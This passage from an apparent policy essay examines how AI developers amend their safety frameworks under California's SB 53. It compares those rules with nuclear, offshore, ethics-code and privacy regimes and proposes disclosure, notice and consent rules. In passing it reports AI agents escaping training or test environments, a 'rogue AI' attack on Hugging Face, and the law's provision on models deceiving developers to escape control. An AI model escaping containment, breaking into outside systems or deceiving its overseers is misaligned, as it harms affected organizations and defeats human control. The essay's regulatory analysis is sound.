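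Anthropic could reply that the pledge lets each company set its own thresholds and that a risk is not intolerable if stopping would make the world less safe. That reading is possible, but it would leave the promise to stop with little meaning, because a signatory could go ahead with almost any model as long as its rivals were reckless.

A developer's board can vote to change its framework but not the Seoul pledge, so outsiders can still compare the company's current policy with what it promised in 2024. However, because no government or court enforces the pledge, a company that departs from it risks only criticism.

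### One document for the law and another for everything else

Anthropic published the first version of its compliance framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI followed in May 2026. Both companies kept their older voluntary policies alongside the new documents. xAI instead published a renamed version of its only framework on December 30, 2025.

A company can have honest reasons for keeping a second document. The legal definition of catastrophe is broader than OpenAI's own, and the EU code covers dangers, such as harmful manipulation, that some voluntary policies leave out. Anthropic, for example, added early risk tiers for manipulation to its compliance framework in March 2026. A company may also be more willing to publish ambitious goals if it does not face a fine for missing them.

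The drawback is that the public may judge a company by one document while the state enforces another. If a strict commitment appears only in the voluntary policy, the developer can argue that breaking it does not violate SB 53. A commitment can also become weaker when it moves from one document to the other. Anthropic's detailed commitments on security audits were replaced by a general sentence that is easier to satisfy, and the state would find it harder to prove that Anthropic broke it.

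The voluntary policy and the compliance framework can also differ for a time. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in the voluntary policy on July 8, 2026, and made the matching change to its compliance framework on July 24. During those 16 days, a model could in principle have crossed the threshold in one document but not the other.

The Attorney General does not have to accept a company's choice of which document counts as its framework. AGORA's text of SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's voluntary policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both plainly fit this definition. The state could argue that a company's voluntary policy and the document it labels as its SB 53 framework together make up the framework it must follow. The company would reply that the law requires it to publish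 "a" framework and that it has chosen which one. The law's wording allows either reading.

Whichever side is right, the ban on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary policy, because it covers anything a developer tells the public about its management of catastrophic risk. A company that announced a strict voluntary rule while secretly ignoring it could face a penalty for the announcement, even if it had no enforceable duty to follow the rule.

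### Disclosure before and after the law took effect

Zhu compared revisions from before January 1, 2026, with those from after it. In the three earlier revisions that came with an account of the changes, developers failed to clearly announce 60% of material changes (92 of 153). In the five later ones, the figure was 67% (160 of 239). The share of changes that developers left out of the account entirely rose from 23% to 35%.

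These numbers do not show that SB 53 made disclosure worse, and Zhu does not claim that they do. The two groups contain different companies, with OpenAI only in the earlier group and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and Anthropic's rate rose while Google DeepMind's fell. With so few revisions, a gap of seven points could also easily be due to chance.

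There was also little reason to expect an improvement. SB 53 requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks, whereas Zhu measured whether readers could find out what had changed. A company could justify a revision well and still mention only a third of its effects.

xAI's case is more troubling. It revised its framework on June 30, 2026, six months after the law took effect, and published no account of the 44 material changes that Zhu counted. If the revision was a "material modification" under the law, xAI had until July 30 to publish a justification. Zhu's definition of "material" applies to single commitments, while the law's applies to the whole framework, but it would be hard to argue that 44 such changes, including the removal of a numerical condition for deployment, were immaterial.

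A justification would also help settle whether that removal, one of the two undecidable amendments, was an ordinary change or equivalent to a violation. This possible breach is easier to check than a claim that xAI broke one of its own rules, because the state only needs to ask xAI where the justification is.

### The first alleged violation

In February 2026, The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation of an SB 53 violation, against OpenAI, after the company released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the group considered OpenAI's commitments legally binding. OpenAI had not yet published its separate compliance framework.

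OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It considered the safeguards necessary only when a model combined high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings of how well models complete tasks on their own.

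OpenAI had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model, treating it as a clarification of ambiguous wording rather than a change to the framework. If the extra condition was already part of the rule, the law did not require OpenAI to publish a new version or a justification. If the condition was new, OpenAI had loosened a requirement on the day that requirement applied, and the old requirement remained in force until OpenAI amended the framework. A developer that can interpret its own framework broadly enough may not need to amend it at all.

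Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, thought the rule was clear. He wrote that OpenAI could have admitted it did not follow its plan, or updated the plan before the release, but instead called the criteria ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. He wrote that a company may choose its own safety plan, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it."

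Both critics accepted that OpenAI could have avoided the accusation by amending its framework in time. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The Midas Project's September complaint about unpublished risk assessments should be easier to prove, because it depends on whether a document exists rather than on how a company interprets a threshold.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

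The Hugging Face break-in in July exposed a different gap. The state concluded that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A reportable incident generally involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

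On August 21, OpenAI asked that California's SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, before release. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

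OpenAI had opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, which Newsom vetoed, and it did not support SB 53 until after he signed it. Calvin found the company's new account of its support "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because many policymakers still did not realize that a model could be dangerous before release. *Business Insider* suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and take credit for restraining them.

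OpenAI's request would have limited what developers could change by amending their frameworks, though it did not concern the amendment process itself. It would have made monitoring models in training a duty under state law, so OpenAI would have had to keep monitoring even if it deleted its own promise to do so. California's legislative session was nearly over when OpenAI made the request, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would accept the same duty voluntarily if the changes did not pass.

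### What California's lawsuit relies on

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general ban on unfair competition, in section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, and a Civil Code provision on public nuisances. It does not name SB 53 as a legal basis. A later passage, quoted in Lansing's *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (2026), describes the case as an action to enforce consumer protection laws and end a public nuisance.

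SB 53 could still play a part under Section 17200, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, because a practice can be unlawful if it violates another statute. But the state's main theory does not depend on SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape, while assuring the public that it monitored and contained them.

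The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Attorney General accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

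The state has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General's office.

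The older laws could apply to some amendments that SB 53 permits. Under SB 53, the question is whether a company followed the framework in force at the time, while a deception case depends on what the company led people to believe. Suppose a developer promises constant monitoring in a blog post, quietly removes the requirement from its framework and then stops monitoring. It has complied with the amended framework, but people who read the post would still believe the monitoring continues. The nuisance claim depends even less on the framework, because an activity can endanger the public whether or not a company's policy allows it.

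The disadvantage is uncertainty. Under SB 53, a developer at least knows in advance that it must follow its published text, whereas a court would have to decide from general principles which safety statements were misleading and which tests amounted to a nuisance.

The Attorney General wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices in question and wants a judge to order changes in how it operates. If the judge orders those changes, OpenAI will have safety requirements that its own board cannot amend without the court's approval.

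## How other fields limit changes to self-written rules

A judge's order takes away a company's power to amend its rules after something has gone wrong. Operators of American nuclear plants and British oil platforms face a similar limit from the start. They write many of their own safety rules and must follow them, but need a regulator's consent before weakening them. American securities and consumer law leave companies freer to change their rules, but may require them to disclose a change or keep an old promise to people who relied on it.

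### Nuclear plans that the operator may change but not weaken

The operator of a nuclear plant writes its own emergency plan, which covers things like who is on duty and how staff will warn nearby towns. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves the plan when it licenses the plant. Section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations then requires the operator to follow the plan and keep it effective.

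The operator may change the plan on its own authority if it performs and keeps an analysis demonstrating that:

- the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness
- the changed plan still meets the federal standards

A change reduces effectiveness if it leaves the operator less able to perform an "emergency planning function", meaning a capability or resource it needs to prepare for or respond to a radiological emergency.

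The effectiveness condition often requires more than the federal standards. An operator whose plan exceeds the minimum cannot cut it back to the minimum without permission. California's SB 53 has no such restriction.

An operator that wants to reduce the plan's effectiveness must apply to the NRC for a license amendment, and cannot make the change until the NRC approves it. The operator sends every affected page and a letter in which it identifies the change, gives the reason and explains why the revised plan will still meet the standards. The agency normally publishes a notice of the application, and people with a stake in the outcome can ask for a hearing. The NRC can let the amendment take effect before any hearing if it finds no significant hazard.

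If a change needs no approval, the operator must send the NRC a report with a summary of its analysis within 30 days after the change takes effect.

Under the Accardi doctrine, an agency must follow its own rules, but only until it amends them. In nuclear licensing, by contrast, an operator violates federal law by weakening its emergency plan without approval, even if it follows the new plan perfectly.

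### One change, step by step

Suppose a plant's emergency plan puts two radiation technicians on every night shift. In an accident, one would take measurements inside the plant while the other estimated the dose reaching people downwind. To save money, the operator wants to keep one technician on shift and have the other on call, an hour away. It would work through these questions:

1. *Is this a change to the plan?* Yes. The definition covers anything the operator modifies, adds or removes.
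2. *Which function does it affect?* It affects the assessment of a release, which officials need when they decide whether to evacuate people.
3. *Does it reduce the operator's capability?* Yes, if drills show that two technicians produce a dose estimate in 15 minutes and one technician doing both jobs needs 40.
4. *Does the plan still meet the federal standards?* Suppose it does. The operator still needs approval, because it has become slower at something it has to do in an emergency.

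The answer could be different if the operator had installed software that let one technician produce the estimate in 15 minutes. The operator could then make the change immediately and report it within 30 days. But it would also have to check whether the second technician had other duties, such as guiding repair crews through contaminated areas. The definition refers to the capability to perform "an" emergency planning function, so a faster dose estimate would not obviously make up for slower repairs. A draft NRC guide covers each function separately.

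Like an AI developer, the operator judges its own change first. Unlike the developer, it has to write down its reasoning, keep that record for at least three years and send a summary to an inspector, who can disagree. The judgment is not always easy, and in 2009 the NRC issued a notice to clarify, among other things, what "decrease in effectiveness" meant.

Similar rules apply to plans for guarding the plant and protecting its computers. An operator needs approval to make these plans less effective and has two months to report other changes. For quality assurance, the system for checking that equipment is properly designed and built, the test is what the written program commits the operator to do. According to the NRC, an operator may revise its program freely if the change "does not reduce the commitments" that the agency accepted. The operator must ask before reducing them, but the change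 counts as accepted if the NRC has not replied within 60 days.

### Changing the method that shows a plant is safe

Section 50.59 governs other changes to a plant and its procedures. The baseline is the safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and explains why it is safe. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator needs a license amendment if a change would do any of eight things. In slightly condensed form, these are:

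- more than minimally increase the frequency or the consequences of an accident that the report already covers
- more than minimally increase the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation that the operator used to establish that the plant was safe

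The last item deals with a problem that also arises in AI, where a developer can change the test or the threshold instead of the safeguard. Suppose the pressure limit for a reactor building is 50 pounds per square inch, and an approved method predicts a peak of 48 after a pipe bursts. The operator wants to modify the cooling system. With the modification, the approved method predicts a peak of 52, over the limit, but a newer method predicts 47.

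An operator that compared the newer method's 47 pounds for the modified plant with the older method's 48 for the unmodified plant would conclude that the modification made the plant slightly safer. But if the newer method predicts 43 for the unmodified plant, the modification raises the pressure by four pounds on either method, and the apparent improvement comes entirely from the change of method.

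The regulator's staff anticipated this in 1997, when they concluded that comparing results from two different methods was not valid, according to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The operator had to analyze the plant before and after the change with the same method, and that method had to be valid itself, for instance because the NRC had already approved it. No such rule applied when Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated research in February 2026.

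### How well the nuclear rules have worked

Until 1999, operators used a vaguer test, under which they needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question", a term that the NRC (1999) proposed to delete. On a literal reading, even a tiny increase in the probability of an accident was enough to require approval. Operators applied the test inconsistently.

The best-known failure was at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The safety analysis for one of its reactors assumed that the operator would move about a third of the fuel into a storage pool during normal refueling, but for years the operator had moved all of it. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, reported the problem to the NRC, and *TIME* put the story on its cover in March 1996. In 1997 the agency proposed a $2.1 million fine for violations at Millstone, a record at the time. A change-control rule had applied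 to the plant throughout, but it was of little use while nobody checked whether the plant's operations matched its documents.

In a final rule that October, the NRC (1999) introduced the current criteria, which allow minimal increases in risk. This made the test less strict on paper but easier to apply consistently across plants.

Another early flaw was that operators could not depart from their license conditions under any circumstances. The NRC proposed and later adopted an exception for emergencies, which applied if the public's safety immediately required a departure and the operator promptly reported it. The exception would have suited the divers on Piper Alpha. Unlike OpenAI's competitor clause, it depends on danger at the operator's own plant, not on another plant's carelessness.

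The NRC now wants to loosen several of these rules. President Trump ordered the agency in May 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale, and in July 2026 it proposed a package that would:

- let operators use numerical estimates of risk, such as the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase is minimal
- let them change some methods of evaluation without approval, under a program for checking models that the NRC had approved
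- apply the effectiveness test only to the most important parts of emergency plans, such as warning the public, assessing releases and staffing
- drop the requirement that people with no direct responsibility for the emergency program review all of it

The technicians in the example would still need to be on shift, because staffing remains on the list. But an operator could probably cut its emergency training to the legal minimum without asking.

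The NRC argues, in part, that the present rules can block improvements. If a better computer model departs from the one in a plant's safety report, the operator may have to apply for a license amendment before using it, and some would rather keep the old model than apply. The NRC also considers the independent reviews redundant because its own inspectors now check the same things. It estimates that the whole package, most of which concerns other subjects, would save $1.86 billion before discounting.

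NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the commission hoped to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency had finalized under the president's order.

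NRC's *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, a paper on the agency's website, sketches a more radical version of the emergency-plan rule, with no effectiveness test. Operators would make every change without prior approval, report it within 30 days and keep the records for the life of the plant. This would make the rules for nuclear emergency plans similar to SB 53, though operators would still have to meet federal standards.

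The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports faster licensing but warns that the reforms must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independent oversight. The strictness of prior approval depends on the regulator, and a government can weaken the regulator's rules. But the NRC at least has to invite comments before it loosens a rule, in this case for 45 days.

### Safety cases for oil platforms

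The 1988 fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator in British waters write a safety case identifying what could cause a major accident on its installation and showing that it has the risks under control. He also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to HSE, the workplace safety regulator.

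Under the current regulations, from 2015, an operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. It must then follow the procedures in the safety case, and failing to do so is a crime. The operator has a defense, similar to the NRC's emergency exception, if it proves that following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety and that there was no time to revise the safety case.

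Operators are expected to keep the safety case up to date and can make minor revisions themselves. A revision that makes a *material* change has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The operator normally has to submit it at least three months ahead, with the changes clearly marked. HSE's guidance broadly treats a change as material if it alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case.

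This solves two problems that Zhu found in AI frameworks, because the regulator sees the equivalent of a redline for every important revision and sees it in advance. An operator that quietly replaced one page, as Meta did in its framework in 2025, would still have to follow the old page.

No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since 1988. This is encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work, because such disasters are rare and the industry made many other changes after Piper Alpha.

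### Disclosing waivers as well as amendments

In 1999, the board of the energy company Enron waived a rule in the company's code of conduct, rather than breaking or amending it. The rule restricted executives from profiting from deals with Enron, and the waiver allowed the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to run investment partnerships that did business with the company. The partnerships helped Enron hide losses and debt, and they earned Fastow at least $30 million, according to the board's later investigation. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

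Congress responded in 2002 with section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A public company must disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if not, why not. It must also promptly disclose any change to the code and any *waiver*, meaning permission for someone not to follow it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, extended the rule to chief executives.

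The company writes the code and can change it without anyone's consent. But it must describe any amendment within four business days, unless the amendment is purely technical, and must disclose any waiver within the same time, including who received it and when. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a modified framework and has no separate rule for waivers.

The SEC also requires a company to disclose an "implicit waiver," which the company grants if it fails to act within a reasonable time after an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code.

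Section 406 has had a disappointing record. In *Placebo Ethics* (2010), the law professor Usha Rodrigues and the finance scholar Mike Stegemoller compared companies' disclosures of waivers with the deals between companies and their insiders reported in other filings. They found that companies rarely disclosed waivers, even when such deals were common. One reason was that a company could write its code so permissively that a questionable deal did not need a waiver. Requiring companies to disclose every departure from their promises therefore also gives them a reason to promise less.

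### Changes that cannot reach back

Gateway Learning sold the children's reading program Hooked on Phonics. Its privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and to notify them of material changes. In the spring of 2003 the company began renting customers' details to marketers, including their children's age ranges and sex. That June it changed the policy to allow this and continued to rent out information it had collected under the old policy.

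In 2004, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, brought a case over the rentals. It objected to those before June because they contradicted the policy then in force. More unusually, it treated the later ones as unlawful too. It considered applying the new policy to old information an unfair practice, and failing to notify customers deceptive.

Gateway settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and not to apply material policy changes to information it had already collected unless the customers actively agreed. It could still set different terms for new customers.

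The FTC therefore grouped people by the promise they had received. This answers the objection that a company must be able to change its mind, an objection that is hard to answer for safety frameworks. Gateway could change its promises for the future, but it could not cancel a promise that customers had already acted on.

A settlement does not bind courts as a judgment would, but the FTC has kept to this position. In a February 2024 blog post, it warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of customers' data could be unfair or deceptive.

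Contract law can be even stricter. If one side may change its promise at any time without notice, a court may find the promise *illusory*, meaning that it never bound anyone. In 2009 a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause in the terms of use of Blockbuster, a video rental company, because Blockbuster could rewrite the terms at any time, even for disputes that had already arisen. In 2002 the Texas Supreme Court had upheld an arbitration program at the oil services company Halliburton. It found the company's promise to arbitrate binding, partly because Halliburton had to give employees ten days' notice before ending the program and could not change it for disputes it already knew about.

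| Device | Who writes the rule | What the writer may change alone | What needs consent | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear emergency plan | plant operator | anything that does not reduce effectiveness and still meets federal standards | any reduction in effectiveness | fines; possible shutdown or loss of license |
| Offshore safety case | platform operator | minor revisions | material changes | criminal prosecution; orders to stop work |
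| Code of ethics (section 406) | company | everything, with disclosure in four business days | nothing | SEC enforcement over missing or false disclosures |
| Privacy policy (FTC) | company | terms for information it collects later | material changes for information it already holds, from the customers | FTC orders; repayment of profits |

### When companies write the rules and the state enforces them

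The nuclear and offshore systems resemble the *enforced self-regulation* that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under their proposal, each company writes its own rules and submits them to a public agency, which approves them or sends them back if they are too lenient. The company's compliance staff do most of the monitoring, and if managers overrule them, the head of compliance must report this to the agency. The state can punish a company that breaks the rules it wrote.

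Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a company knows its own operations better than any official, so it can write rules that fit those operations. It can also change its rules faster than a legislature can change a law. Staff may take the rules more seriously because the company wrote them.

SB 53 adopts the enforcement half of this system but not the approval half.

Some evidence suggests that requiring companies to plan for safety changes what they do. Lori Bennear (2007) studied American states that made factories write plans for reducing their use or release of toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry the plans out. She compared about 31,000 plants and found that those subject to planning rules cut their releases by more. The factories reported their own releases, but they could count them in pounds.

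Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair (2009) studied safety management in Australian mining and found that good systems at headquarters often achieved little at individual mines. Where middle managers were unconvinced or workers distrusted the company, people filled in the forms and kept working as they had before.

In September 2006 a British military Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, with the consultancy QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards open. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years, which made the safety case a paperwork exercise to confirm that belief.

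Regulators can be careless too. When BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the company had an oil spill response plan that the Minerals Management Service had approved. The plan listed walruses among the animals to protect, though none live in the Gulf, and gave contact details for a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. Members of Congress found that four other oil companies had nearly identical plans, three of which also mentioned walruses. The agency had approved those plans as well, and it also collected the government's income from offshore drilling.

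The last detail is typical of *capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Cullen had found the same conflict of interest in Britain's Department of Energy. Enforced self-regulation may be especially vulnerable to capture, because the agency negotiates with each company separately and depends on it for information. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and letting them take part in the negotiations, so that they can object if the regulator and the company become too close.

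These failures all happened because the company that wrote a document and the official who accepted it could both be satisfied with it without anyone testing whether it worked. Drills, inspections and reports from staff such as Galatis show whether the document matches what happens at the plant.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The greatest difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure how effective an AI safeguard is. A nuclear plant, by contrast, must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and drills can test this. If a change to its plan raises the time from 12 minutes to 20, the operator and the NRC can hardly disagree that the plan has become less effective.

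If an AI developer replaced tests by outside experts with continuous monitoring by another model, the monitoring might catch problems that occasional tests miss, or it might share the blind spots of the model it watches. AI has no equivalent of the 15-minute standard for judging whether the change made the safeguard less effective. A developer that had to show "no reduction in effectiveness" could usually produce a plausible analysis, and a regulator would struggle to refute it.

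The criterion of a minimal increase in risk would be even harder to apply. Nuclear engineers can estimate the frequency of many accidents from decades of records on pumps, valves and power failures, but AI developers have no such records for catastrophes. They also have no clearly defined risk tolerance to compare an increase with.

A test based on the text, like the one for nuclear quality assurance, is more promising. A regulator can usually tell from the wording alone whether a commitment has become weaker, as Zhu's coders could. But such a test would also flag changes that improve safety, possibly including Anthropic's longer interval between tests.

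The starting point also differs, because the NRC compares a change with a plan it has already checked against federal standards and approved, whereas no regulator approved the first version of any AI framework. A rule against weakening frameworks would hold Anthropic to the most demanding of the twelve and Cohere to the least demanding. It would also give developers a reason to promise less, as section 406 did for companies writing codes of ethics.

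AI developers also revise their rules much faster. An offshore operator submits a material change three months in advance. Anthropic published version 3.3 of its policy three months and two days after version 3.0 took effect. A mandatory delay might have led the company to draft version 3.0 more carefully. But a long delay could be dangerous if a developer discovered that one of its safeguards did not work. The nuclear and offshore rules avoid some delays by letting operators strengthen many of their arrangements without waiting for approval.

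Nuclear and offshore operators need permission to operate. If the NRC finds serious gaps in a plant's emergency preparedness and the operator does not fix them within four months, the commission must decide whether to shut the plant down. An AI developer in California needs no license to train or release a model, so the state has no license to withhold when a company weakens its framework.

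## Rules that would separate amendment from violation in AI

A government that doesn't license AI developers could still make it harder for them to weaken their frameworks. The mildest rules would only require a developer to list and explain its changes. Stricter rules would require it to wait or get someone else's consent before acting on them. Under a consent rule, a developer that acted on a weakened framework before getting consent would commit a violation, as a nuclear plant operator would.

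### Listing every change and explaining the weakenings

Zhu proposes an *enumeration duty*. A developer would have to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it made the commitment stricter or looser, in a form that readers can check against the text. California requires developers to explain only why a framework changed, and the EU code requires them to explain how and why. In Zhu's view, a developer can satisfy both with a general statement, such as that it made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive. An enumeration would have to identify each requirement that became looser.

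The duty would take little work to meet. The revision with the most changes in Zhu's study, Anthropic's version 3.0, had 86 material ones, and its drafters could probably list them within days.

Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but that would make the duty easy to evade. The redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy marked all five material changes but gave no direction for two of them. Zhu also warns that a developer could mark every edit and leave the important ones unflagged. Requiring both a redline and a list would be better. A developer could still describe a weakening as a clarification, but only for a specific sentence that anyone could look up.

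The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes close to this standard. In one of its five items, Anthropic explains that it will now share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Readers can tell that this is a weakening, and Anthropic gives its reason, which is that some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

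A stricter rule would require developers to give a reason like this whenever they weaken their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues think outsiders need such reasons to recognize a retreat. A good reason would compare the risk under both the old and new wording with a stated limit on the risk the developer will accept.

A developer could evade this rule with stock phrases. Anthropic's explanation that a new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern" could justify almost any change to a threshold. To prevent this, the rule could require the developer to report how its latest model fares under both the old and new wording. Lawyers would probably still advise companies to write as little as possible, because a false reason could count as a misleading statement under California law.

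### Slowing a change down

A notice rule would require a developer to publish a proposed weakening some time, say 60 days, before it took effect. American agencies usually have to give such notice, but Anthropic does not promise to. Employees who had joined because of a commitment could then object before the developer dropped it, and officials could ask questions.

The developer would not have to listen to them, and a well-organized company could plan to weaken its framework two months before each release. But it would have to choose the new wording before it had its final test results, which would make it harder to fit the rule to the model. The main drawback is that early notice of a new threshold for cyberattacks, for example, might reveal to competitors what the next model can do.

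A *freeze* would stop a developer from weakening a requirement while assessing a model against it. Halliburton's arbitration program had a similar limit. It is hard to decide when an assessment begins. Large developers test models almost continuously, so a freeze that covered all testing might never end. If the freeze began only with the formal assessment, a developer could weaken the requirement the day before.

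Tying the rules to the model would be simpler. Each model would stay under the framework in force when its main training run began, and any weakening would apply only to later models. Gateway Learning's settlement over its privacy policy worked similarly. A developer might try to evade the rule by giving an existing model a little extra training and calling it new, so the rule would need to define "new model", perhaps based on computing power. However, a bad rule would govern at least one more model.

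### Requiring someone else's agreement

Another possible rule would have an outsider confirm whether OpenAI's competitor clause has been triggered, which OpenAI now does itself. Stelling and colleagues warn that if developers measure risk relative to competitors, standards could weaken across the industry. An outside check would at least stop a developer from loosening its safeguards because of a rumor.

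The outsider would have to see both companies' safeguards, which rivals are unlikely to show each other. A government testing body is the most plausible candidate. In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) asks Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for frontier AI safety, evaluate the most capable models. The agenda does not propose that the center confirm competitor clauses or approve changes to frameworks.

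OpenAI could avoid the check by weighing the rival's model in an ordinary decision about safeguards, which its framework already allows, so the rule would have to cover any decision that relies on what a competitor has done. Anthropic has an internal version of such a rule. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, but the policy doesn't define a major role.

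Requiring prior approval would do the most to separate amendment from violation. A change that weakened a framework would not take effect until someone outside the company accepted it. Nuclear and offshore operators already follow such a rule. The approver would need staff who understand the tests, and it would have to answer quickly. A deadline could help, with the change counting as approved if the approver had not answered by then, as in nuclear quality assurance.

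A developer could get around prior approval by reinterpreting a rule instead of amending it, as the Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex. It could also keep its real standards in blog posts, which is where OpenAI described its safeguards for Astra. The approver would therefore need the power to settle disputes over what a rule means, and the approval requirement would have to cover every document in which a developer sets a required safeguard.

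A legal minimum would apply whatever the framework said. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk is one example, and New York's abandoned ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would have been another. Anthropic's policy similarly says the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

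Choosing the minimum is hard because nobody can measure well how effective a safeguard is. Companies may weaken their frameworks to match a minimum that is too low, while even careful developers may be unable to meet one that is too high. A developer could also evade the minimum by testing its models so poorly that it never finds out they are dangerous enough for the minimum to apply.

### Who could hold the power to consent

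Nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind appears to have a veto over changes to their frameworks. The European Commission comes closest, because it can penalize a company whose weakened framework no longer meets the AI Act, but companies do not need the Commission's approval before making a change.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most developed candidate inside a company. Version 3.2 of the policy gave it the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and the right to regular briefings. But the Trust has only a right to be consulted about amendments, so the board could consult it and then amend the policy to remove these new powers.

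Anthropic could fix this by requiring the Trust's consent to any weakening, including any weakening of the consent requirement itself. The change would need no new law and could take effect immediately. But Anthropic created the Trust, so skeptics might not regard its approval as independent. Other developers would also need to set up a similar body.

An embedded evaluator, an outside organization whose staff work inside the company, would know more about the tests than almost any official. It could tell whether a new threshold corrected a mistake or let a particular model through. But an evaluator that objects may lose its access or income. To reduce this risk, Anthropic's policy is that its outside reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. They may publish criticism of the company's conduct, but they have no vote on the policy.

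### Limits that developers would agree on together

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers jointly limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

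OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower scores. A number is harder to reinterpret than a phrase like "dramatic acceleration", but perplexity measures general ability, so it would not show whether a model can help build a weapon or whether its safeguards work.

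In arguing for shared rules, Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. A joint limit would also address the problem of developers amending their own rules, because no developer could loosen it alone.

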